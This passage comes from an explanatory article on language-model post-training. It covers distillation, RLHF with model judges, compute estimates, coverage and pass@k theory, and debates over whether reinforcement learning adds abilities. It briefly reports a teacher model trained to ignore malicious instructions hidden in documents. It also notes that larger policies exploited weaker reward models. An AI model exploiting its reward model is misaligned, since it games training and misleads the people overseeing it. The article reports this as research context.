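Developers can also repeat the whole process. NVIDIA trained new teachers from the distilled student and then distilled those teachers back into the student, which brought small gains on most tests. However, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then fell, so the developers split distillation into two stages and gave quickly improving skills more weight in the first.

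### Where human preferences still enter

Programs can now check much of what InstructGPT's developers left to human comparisons, including some safety behaviour. For example, one of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teacher models learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. For each task, a program checked whether the model had followed the hidden instruction.

Human judgement matters most for qualities such as tone, helpfulness and good writing, but even there a model often applies it. Xiaomi used a model judge with detailed rubrics to score helpfulness and safety. For V4, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with the model being trained, which scores its own answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small and varied set of human annotations, but doesn't say how small. Because the same model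 writes and scores the answers, a blind spot could affect both.

NVIDIA kept a distinct RLHF stage but moved it into the chat teacher's training. Its researchers had noticed that larger policies increasingly exploited weaker reward models, so they built the reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. This reward model reasons before it scores a pair of answers, and it can follow written principles. After each round of RLHF, the researchers looked for weaknesses in the chat teacher and could target them by changing the principles, without retraining the reward model. They also mixed RLHF into the training of another teacher, which focused on following precise instructions and factual accuracy, to keep it from adapting too narrowly to automatic checks.

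In the first distillation stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super, 20 percent of the prompts went to the RLHF-trained teacher, 35 percent to the teacher for agentic tasks, and 25 percent to the reasoning teacher. Human preferences reach the final model indirectly, by shaping a judge that shapes the RLHF-trained teacher, which the student then imitates on some of its prompts. The student may also pick up traits from that teacher that nobody intended.

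### The shift in compute

Post-training once took far less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Instruction finetuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning 60, together 1.8 percent of the pretraining compute. These figures exclude training the smaller reward model and the labelers' work.

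As late as June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining. Its more recent estimate, which Lambert reproduces, is very different:

| Share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute (analyst's estimate) | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |

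The companies have not published these numbers. The estimate covers all of their computing, including what they use to serve customers, while the InstructGPT figures cover the training of one model. A smaller share for pretraining does not necessarily mean less pretraining. If total compute grew about tenfold over the period, the amount used for pretraining stayed roughly the same.

Much of the new compute goes into generating attempts at long tasks. Lambert cites Microsoft AI figures covering a million attempts in one day of a training run. The median mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes, while the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Model judges require additional compute, and long contexts require more memory. To save time during distillation, NVIDIA had Nemotron 3 Ultra write only one turn of most agentic tasks, and its researchers don't yet know whether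 the model would have learned more from complete attempts.

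## Why post-training needs a capable base model

Developers almost always start post-training from a model already trained on a huge amount of text. Researchers give three main reasons for this. First, reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already writes occasionally. Second, there are too few human labels to teach a concept from scratch. Third, in early experiments, the same post-training that helped large models made small ones worse. The first reason has the best support, although it is weaker when the reward gives credit for partial progress. The third has held up poorly since those early experiments.

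### The arithmetic of sampling

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so the difficulty on hard problems is getting the first success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 16,000 attempts |
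|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | almost certain |
| 1% | 15% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | almost certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 1.6% |

A developer who samples 16 answers at a time would have to return to the same problem 1,000 times to reach the 16,000 samples in the last column. That takes a lot of compute, but it is enough to find correct answers when the model's success rate is 0.1 percent. At a rate of one in a million, the developer would probably still find none.

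Clay and colleagues tested the argument by changing how likely a behaviour was before reinforcement learning began. The behaviour was writing a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates, and a model earned its reward only for the exact words. Some copies of each model first went through finetuning that made the quotation more likely. The researchers then drew 10,000 samples before and after reinforcement learning:

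| Model | Wrote the quotation before | Wrote the quotation after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, first finetuned on the quotation | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The largest model never wrote the quotation, so it earned no reward and learned nothing. A model about a fifth of its size learned the task almost perfectly after finetuning gave it an initial 8 percent chance of success. Qwen3-1.7B might have passed 10 percent in a longer run, since Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps before improving rapidly.

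The arithmetic is too pessimistic because it treats each problem separately. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on easy ones may raise the success rate on a harder one before the model has ever solved it, though reciting a fixed sentence does not help in this way.

### Coverage

Coverage is the general name for how much probability a model already gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by comparing the reference model with p\*, the best policy under a KL penalty:

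coverage coefficient = the largest value of p\*(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) over all requests x and answers y

In the earlier example with three answers and β = 1, the probability of answer C rose from 0.05 to 0.42, so the coefficient is about 8. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers you would have to draw from the reference model to get a very good one, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

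Foster and colleagues proved that the number of answers an algorithm has to sample grows with this coefficient, up to a limit that depends on β. An algorithm can avoid this only by collecting rewards for a large share of all possible answers, which is impractical for text. The proof uses a case where a single hidden answer earns the reward. To find it, an algorithm can either keep sampling from the base model until the answer appears, or search through possible settings of the model until one favours that answer, which takes time exponential in the number of features the model uses.

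Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that keeps poor coverage from increasing the number of rewards needed. It samples many answers but requests rewards only for those that would add information to the ones already rated. With this algorithm, a better base model in theory reduces computation more than it reduces the number of rewards. Common methods such as online DPO request a reward for every answer they sample, so poor coverage increases both.

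Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that depends on how many attempts are available. Let p_good be a distribution over good answers. For N attempts, they calculate how often an answer drawn from p_good is one that the model underrates by a factor of N or more:

Cov_N = P[ p_good(y|x) / p_model(y|x) ≥ N ]

Lower values of Cov_N are better. If the model makes about N attempts and a reliable checker picks the best, the result falls short of p_good by roughly Cov_N. Low Cov_N is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-n sampling to work. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

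This measure can disagree with the pretraining loss. Suppose every problem has one right answer. Model A gives that answer a probability of 0.5 on every problem. Model B gives it a probability of nearly 1 on 95 percent of problems and 0.0001 on the rest.

| | Average loss | Accuracy with one attempt | Accuracy with 100 attempts | Cov₁₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.69 | 50% | almost 100% | 0 |
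| Model B | 0.46 | 95% | 95% | 5% |

Model A is the better candidate for reinforcement learning, even though Model B has the lower loss and nearly twice the accuracy. Model A solves each problem on some attempts, while Model B would probably stay close to 95 percent accuracy.

Chen and colleagues observed something similar when they trained small models to reason about graphs. As training continued, the models' predictions kept getting closer to the training data on average, but coverage sometimes got worse. When the models had many attempts, coverage predicted success better than this average closeness did.

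Their main theorem, which is more encouraging, is that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss as the training data grows. The loss on a whole answer tends to rise with the answer's length, but coverage need not get worse. This helps explain why reinforcement learning works on long solutions. However, the guarantee applies to the kinds of answers in the training data, so the data has to contain good ones.

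### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analysed reinforcement learning that rewards only fully correct answers. If the base model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of answers that need checking grows in proportion to 1/α, so halving α doubles the number of checks.

If the base model does hardly better than choosing tokens at random, the number of attempts needed to produce a correct answer can grow exponentially with the answer's length. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens and answers of 128 tokens, random guessing succeeds about once in 32¹²⁸ attempts, a number with 193 digits.

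In a small synthetic experiment, a pretrained model's chance of a right answer was below one in a trillion on 4 of 32 groups of problems. The model then went through 4,000 reinforcement learning updates with 1,024 answers each, or about 128,000 attempts per group. It improved on problems where it had started with a reasonable chance of answering correctly, but its success rate on those four groups stayed at zero.

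The result also implies a lower limit on the overall error rate. If pretraining leaves a model with no real chance on 5 percent of problems, reinforcement learning can't efficiently bring the error much below 5 percent. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that, in the worst case, no other algorithm with the same base model and the same kind of reward does much better. They call this limit the base model barrier.

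They also looked for signs of it in a real model by having Qwen3-8B and its base version each make 64 attempts at each of 500 competition problems. Post-training had raised the success rate across most of the difficulty range, but both models failed every attempt at the hardest problems. This is consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it, because 64 attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from one in a thousand.

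The theorem rests on assumptions that don't hold for real language models. The most important is that the model is linear, meaning that only its last layer learns and the features below it stay fixed. Reinforcement learning on a real network also changes those features, so practice on one kind of problem could make another kind easier, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof also assumes that each problem has only one correct sequence of tokens. A real mathematics problem has many acceptable solutions, and the model's chance of solving it is the sum of their probabilities. The theorem is a good explanation of why training stalls on problems that a model never solves, but it doesn't identify those problems for a given language model.

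### Credit for partial progress

Rewards for individual steps make the search much easier. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole solution once in 1,024 attempts. If a checker marks each step and the model can retry the wrong ones, it needs about two tries per step, or 20 in all.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that the same thing happens in their setting when the reward checks the answer after every token. In the worst case, the main term in the number of checks falls from 32¹²⁸ to 32 × 128, or 4,096. In their experiment, this kind of reward raised the success rate on the four groups where the ordinary reward had produced no improvement. Foster and colleagues have a related result for algorithms that explore one token or one step at a time. Under an extra assumption, the computation needed depends on coverage of individual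 tokens, which is usually much better than coverage of whole answers.

Clay and colleagues tried partial credit on an AIME competition problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9 percent of attempts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer raised this to 10.2 percent. When a model judge also gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, the rate rose to 92.2 percent. For the film quotation, a reward based on how many letters the model got wrong brought Qwen3-1.7B from about 0.5 percent to nearly 50 percent.

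Clay and colleagues conclude that good enough partial rewards can teach behaviours that the base model almost never shows. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds. The 3.9 percent success rate is low but not negligible, and it comes from 5 successes in 128 attempts at a single problem. When they first trained the model to avoid the right answer, so that it never solved the problem, partial rewards taught it many of the intermediate steps but never produced a correct final answer.

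Someone also had to know the solution in advance to define the experiment's five steps. The theory assumes an error-free step checker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn such a checker efficiently, and a flawed one would give the policy more to exploit.

### What a few thousand labels can teach

One argument that post-training needs a capable base model is that human labels contain little information. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so one ranking contains at most 18.5 bits. All the rankings together contain at most about 76 kilobytes, and less in practice because labelers often disagree. That seems far too little to teach a network what a contradiction or an insult is, but it could be enough to indicate which of the distinctions the network already makes should affect an answer's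 score. The written example answers contain more information than the rankings but are still tiny compared with the pretraining data.

A capable model may need little feedback. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT, which had written the summaries, produced 20 revisions of each one, and software picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment. The researchers then finetuned the original GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. Judges preferred the finetuned model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 51 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for GPT-3 before finetuning.

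Most of that gain did not come from the comments, since finetuning GPT-3 on InstructGPT's first drafts, with no feedback, already raised the figure to 44 percent. InstructGPT had learned from tens of thousands of human labels, so the result depended on much more human feedback than the 100 comments. In a direct comparison, judges preferred the model trained on revisions to the one trained on first drafts 57 percent of the time, with a standard error of 5 points.

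The same researchers tested which models could use feedback. Each model received a sentence with offensive words in it and an instruction to remove particular ones. The sizes of the smaller models are outside estimates:

| Approximate size | GPT-3, correct revisions | InstructGPT, correct revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
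| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

At the largest size, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, so the ability to act on this kind of comment seems to have come from pretraining.

Early work on agents shows that training on human labels can give a model abilities it did not already have. Christiano and colleagues trained agents with no pretraining on other data. For eight simulated robotics tasks, they used 700 human comparisons per task, which is under an hour of work. Across the robotics and Atari experiments, the agents learned most of the tasks with between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did.

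The difference is probably in what the labels had to convey. The true rewards in the robotics tasks were simple functions of distances, positions and speeds, and a small network can learn something like "further forward is better" from a few hundred choices. The agents learned the skill itself through long practice in a simulator. Labelers could compare even clumsy movements, since one fall may carry a robot further than another.

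Learning from preferences without pretraining is much harder for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Labelers comparing outputs from an untrained language model would have almost no basis for preferring one to another. Pretraining makes the model's answers differ in ways that people care about. The argument from labels therefore applies to language models as they are trained today, but not to all learning from preferences.

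### What happened to the size threshold

In 2021, instruction finetuning seemed to help only models above a certain size. Wei and colleagues applied the FLAN procedure to models of five sizes and tested them on types of task left out of training. Finetuning substantially improved the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but worsened those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The researchers suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

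Bai and colleagues reported a similar split for RLHF in a 2022 paper that preceded *Constitutional AI*. RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests, a loss researchers call an alignment tax, but raised the scores of large models.

Even at the time, there were signs that the threshold depended on more than model size. T0, which had only 11 billion parameters but used a different base model and more varied instructions, did well on new types of task. Labelers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3.

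Much smaller models now benefit from post-training, even on tests their training data did not cover. For example, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model improved on one such test, a Chinese mathematics benchmark.

One likely reason for the change is that small models now get much better pretraining. FLAN's largest base model trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, while today's models usually train on at least 5 trillion. Midtraining now often adds instructions and worked solutions. The training data for an 8-billion-parameter model in 2026 therefore covers much more than the data for a model of the same size in 2021.

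Very small models trained on little text gain even less from instruction finetuning. In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) trained models with 100 million and 140 million parameters on about 91 million words, meant to approximate what a ten-year-old child has encountered. They then finetuned the models on telephone conversations and on questions and answers based on a simplified version of Wikipedia. This helped slightly when the models were finetuned again for specific tests, but it brought no consistent gain on tests without that extra step. The tests without it mostly measured grammar and general knowledge through the probabilities the models gave to sentences, so they could have missed an improvement in answering questions.

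### Reinforcement learning before pretraining is finished

Reinforcement learning can work after surprisingly little pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They then applied GRPO to these checkpoints, rewarding correct final answers to school mathematics problems.

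A common rule of thumb recommends roughly 20 billion training tokens for a model of this size, but a copy trained on only 4 billion improved from about 2 percent to about 18 percent on GSM8K. For copies trained on at least 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as finetuning on one worked solution per problem followed by reinforcement learning.

As the sampling argument predicts, training was unreliable when the starting success rate was this low. For some copies pretrained on 4 to 10 billion tokens, whether a run improved at all depended on the random seed. The researchers report results from the runs that worked, so a developer could reach 18 percent but should not expect to.

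The pretraining mix was also unusually favourable. It included FLAN's instructions, and 20 percent of it was mathematics, so the earliest successful checkpoint had already been trained on about 800 million tokens of mathematics. A model pretrained on 4 billion tokens of ordinary web pages would probably have done much worse.

On harder competition-style problems, reinforcement learning on the unfinished models worked less well than finetuning on worked solutions. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of improving the base model. A model four times larger, trained on the same text, scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning but gained no more from it. Training a model of the original size on an additional 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning made the gain substantially larger, and reinforcement learning then matched finetuning on one worked solution per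 problem.

The researchers also tried sampling more answers to each problem. Within the range they tried, this made no difference to the final result, even though more attempts should, by simple arithmetic, raise the chance of a success. Better pretraining data did improve the result.

Finetuning on worked solutions is another way to give a model correct solutions that it fails to find by sampling. The dataset had an average of 23 correct solutions per problem. On the easier problems, a model finetuned on all of these solutions was more likely than one trained by reinforcement learning to solve a problem at least once in 8 or 32 attempts. The researchers note that so many good solutions are rarely available.

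### Reasoning habits

A base model's answers may matter less than how it works towards them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reviews a 2025 study by Gandhi and colleagues, who looked for four habits in models' written reasoning:

- checking results
- abandoning an approach that isn't working
- setting intermediate goals
- working backwards from the desired result

Models that lacked these habits improved less than others under the same reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining on text rich in these habits enabled a model that had stopped improving to make substantial gains.

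This fits the sampling argument if we treat the habits as answers to smaller problems. Reinforcement learning can make checking more common if the model sometimes checks its work and succeeds more often when it does. If the model never checks, there is nothing to reinforce. The habits also raise the success rate directly, since a model that notices a mistake can still reach the right answer. Reasoning traces in midtraining probably help later stages both by giving reinforcement learning habits to reinforce and by raising the success rate.

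However, Qu found that small models could reliably perform every step of a synthetic task and still fail to learn the whole task by reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution. After a modest amount of finetuning on complete solutions, the models sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning could then raise their success rate.

### When a better score leads to a worse model

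The base model with the lowest loss, or the finetuned model with the highest accuracy, may not be the best starting point for the next stage. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which a better next-token predictor did not lead to better performance on later tasks. One of them, by Springer and colleagues in 2025, found that models can be harder to finetune if they are overtrained, meaning pretrained on a very large amount of text for their size.

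Most small models are now heavily overtrained by the usual rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule gives 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, so training one on 5 trillion tokens uses about 30 times that amount. Developers do this deliberately, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a large one of similar ability. These models still respond well to post-training, so the benefits of the extra text seem to outweigh the harm in many cases. The harm may still be a reason to finetune several pretraining checkpoints and compare the results instead of using only the last one.

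Accuracy after instruction finetuning can mislead in the same way. Qu describes another 2025 study, led by a different Kang from the one cited earlier, which found that models with higher scores before reinforcement learning could end up with lower scores after it. One possible explanation is that, as in the example of Models A and B, a finetuned model can earn a high score by always solving most problems and never solving the rest, which leaves reinforcement learning with little to learn from.

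In that study, the loss on examples held out of training and pass@k with many attempts both predicted the final result much better. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that a base model's pass@k before reinforcement learning generally predicted its pass@k afterwards. They suggest measuring pass@k as a cheap test that developers could run before paying for a full training run.

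## Whether post-training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it samples itself, so some researchers conclude that post-training adds no abilities and only makes existing ones easier to use. Others have trained models to solve problems that those models had failed in every attempt before the training. The disagreement began over how much a model could learn from a thousand instruction finetuning examples, and it spread to reinforcement learning in 2025.

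### One thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

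The researchers finetuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens), without reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. The requests covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with other models' answers. They rated LIMA's as equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat the same Llama model finetuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

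LIMA's finetuning data contained no multi-turn conversations, yet the model could hold one, and adding 30 sample dialogues made it much better at this. Thirty dialogues are hardly enough to teach a model what a conversation is, so this is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis.

### Which tokens change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested how post-training changes a model's predictions. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests, then checked how its base model ranked each token in the answers. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent. Many of the remaining tokens set the tone or expressed caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Tokens that carried facts rarely changed. The two models' predictions also grew more alike further into an answer.

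At every position in this test, the base model received the chat model's answer up to that point. The result therefore shows that it could continue a good answer, which is easier than starting one. A single changed token can also determine what follows. Once a reply opens with an apology, for example, both models will probably continue with a refusal. In a 500-token solution, 8 percent is 40 tokens, any of which might be the step that makes the solution correct.

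Lin and colleagues therefore tried to supply the right start with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges before each request, 1,011 tokens in all. OpenAI models rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety:

| Base model | With a simple template | With URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
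| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, the prompt did better than the developers' own post-training. But Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and agents may still need finetuning.

### What more examples improve

Ratings of this kind can reward style over substance. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, finetuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy answered 14.7 percent of GSM8K problems correctly, and the mathematics copy answered 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24 percent. GPT-4o apparently rated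 chatty explanations with wrong results above terse correct ones.

The researchers also finetuned models on growing amounts of data, up to 10,000 examples. Scores in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions followed a power law:

score ∝ D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task, so every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor. The researchers also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500.

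Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis an oversimplification at best. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough for every task, but weaker evidence that finetuning creates abilities, because a model could also improve steadily by learning to use its existing skills more reliably.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the two by changing only a model's output layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. This made a base model about as safe as the post-trained version, but left a gap in mathematics and on TruthfulQA. The gap could mean that post-training adds something deeper, or that the base model already had the skill in a form that a new output layer can't extract.

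### How much information a model needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced "superficial" with something measurable:

complexity of a task at score δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ using that model

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all in compressed form. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model and a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so every measurement is an upper limit.

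A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the share of GSM8K problems that Olmo 3 32B solved from less than 30 percent to 72.2 percent, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent. The researchers used a checkpoint from before midtraining, so midtraining data can't explain the result.

Other gains took far more information. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After the developers' full post-training, enlarging the program beyond about one kilobyte made almost no difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a high score possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. However, SmolLM3's best score also rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, so post-training seems to have done more than make an existing score easier to reach. The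 post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may account for part of the increase.

Program length measures information but not computation, so training may discover something new even when the program is short. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet programs that started from little more than those rules found strategies that surprised experts. Similarly, a list of problems and a way to check answers can be short, but reinforcement learning on them may run for weeks.

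### Counting attempts

The argument about reinforcement learning relies mainly on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a base model solves every problem in 2 percent of attempts. After training, it always solves 80 percent of the problems and never solves the rest:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
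| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can still solve a fifth of the problems that the trained model can no longer solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images. With one attempt per problem, models trained by RLVR beat their starting models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RLVR-trained version after 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

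The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had not. On AIME 2024, the base model had solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues then measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, and found them among the kinds of answers it was most likely to write. The evidence for this second finding is thin, since it comes from 16 answers to each of two problems.

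The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference. PPO, GRPO and four others all left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled by finetuning on DeepSeek R1's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts. In these experiments, imitating a stronger model extended what the smaller one could solve and reinforcement learning did not, although many people think of finetuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery.

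The experiments were small by current standards. The researchers compared algorithms by training on 2,000 problems. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, and they left open whether a model given much more training would eventually overtake the base model. Their coding and image tests started from already post-trained models, so those results compare two stages of post-training.

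### What pass@k misses

A model can get an AIME problem right by luck. Answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23 percent chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts, and a 63 percent chance in 1,000. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly, and the trained model for four of six. Coding tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same trend as mathematics. Luck probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, but it adds noise when models get many attempts, and AIME has only 30 problems a year.

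Pass@k also depends on the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the sampled answers are. Reinforcement learning tends to make answers less varied, so extra attempts add less. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k rose slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Even 256 attempts can miss rare successes, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 about 77 percent of the time.

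### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's likely answers likelier, a different way of drawing answers should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution:

p_sharp(y) = p_base(y)^α / Z, with α greater than 1

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 4, an answer that was three times as probable as another becomes 81 times as probable.

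Lowering the temperature also sharpens a distribution, but only one token at a time. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to six different answers, each with an overall probability of 0.1. Opening B has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same answer. If we raise each token's probability to the power of 4 and rescale, opening A appears 84 percent of the time. If we do the same with whole answers, opening B appears 98 percent of the time, because its one answer is four times as probable as any of the others. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, explains that sharpening whole answers favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many less likely ones.

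Since Z is impossible to compute, the software repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep the changes that make the whole answer more probable. Each answer takes extra computation, but the method needs no training or answer key.

The best policy under a KL penalty is the same sharpened distribution if the reward is the base model's own log-probability for the answer and β is 1/(α − 1). Sharpening is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning that rewards the model's confidence in an answer instead of checking whether the answer is correct.

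Karan and Du report single-attempt results on par with, and sometimes better than, those of a leading reinforcement learning method. Their method worked less well in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base. On AIME 2025, it raised accuracy from 9.6 to 13.8 percent, but always taking the most probable token reached 13.3 percent. It did not improve accuracy on 90 older AIME problems. Across these tests, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12 to 22 percent.

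Sharpening, which makes a base model's most likely answers even more likely, can only help when those answers tend to be right. Reinforcement learning that checks answers for correctness can also promote a correct answer that the base model rarely produces, so the two methods aren't equivalent in general, even if their results match on some benchmarks.

### Rewards that carry no information

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or tended to favour wrong answers. The models couldn't have learned mathematics from such rewards, so the improvement must have come from something they already had. Qwen2.5-Math, for instance, began to write code in its reasoning more often. Other model families didn't improve consistently.

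Clay and colleagues examined how the effect depends on the requests used in training. They gave every answer a random reward between 0 and 1:

| Model | Requests in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100 mathematics problems | Higher scores on two mathematics tests |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10,000 varied conversations | Little gain on one test, a lower score on the other |
| Olmo 3 after instruction finetuning | 100 mathematics problems | GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, other abilities mostly survived |
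| Olmo 3 after instruction finetuning | 10,000 mixed requests | Mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed |

Clay and colleagues' explanation is that a model samples its common answers more often, so those answers collect more of the random rewards. Repeating a narrow set of problems then concentrates the model on habits it already has, which helps if the habits are good. This explanation is probably incomplete, because a reward that is independent of the answer does not favour any answer on average. Some other part of the training, perhaps clipping, would have to favour the common ones. Clay and colleagues did not test this by varying the algorithm.

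A higher mathematics score for a Qwen model is weak evidence that the model learned something from a new reward or training method. Training with a random reward is a useful control. Most of the mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues also used Qwen models, which may have had unusually little left to learn from their training problems.

### Longer training, a little teaching and new combinations

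ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a well-known counterexample from 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model solves. This is plausible because a longer run has more chances to hit rare successes.

Cai and colleagues added a small amount of teaching to reinforcement learning. In each round, they first sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find where the model started to fail. They finetuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems: 10 that it had solved only after many attempts and 10 that it had failed to solve. Then they ran ordinary GRPO.

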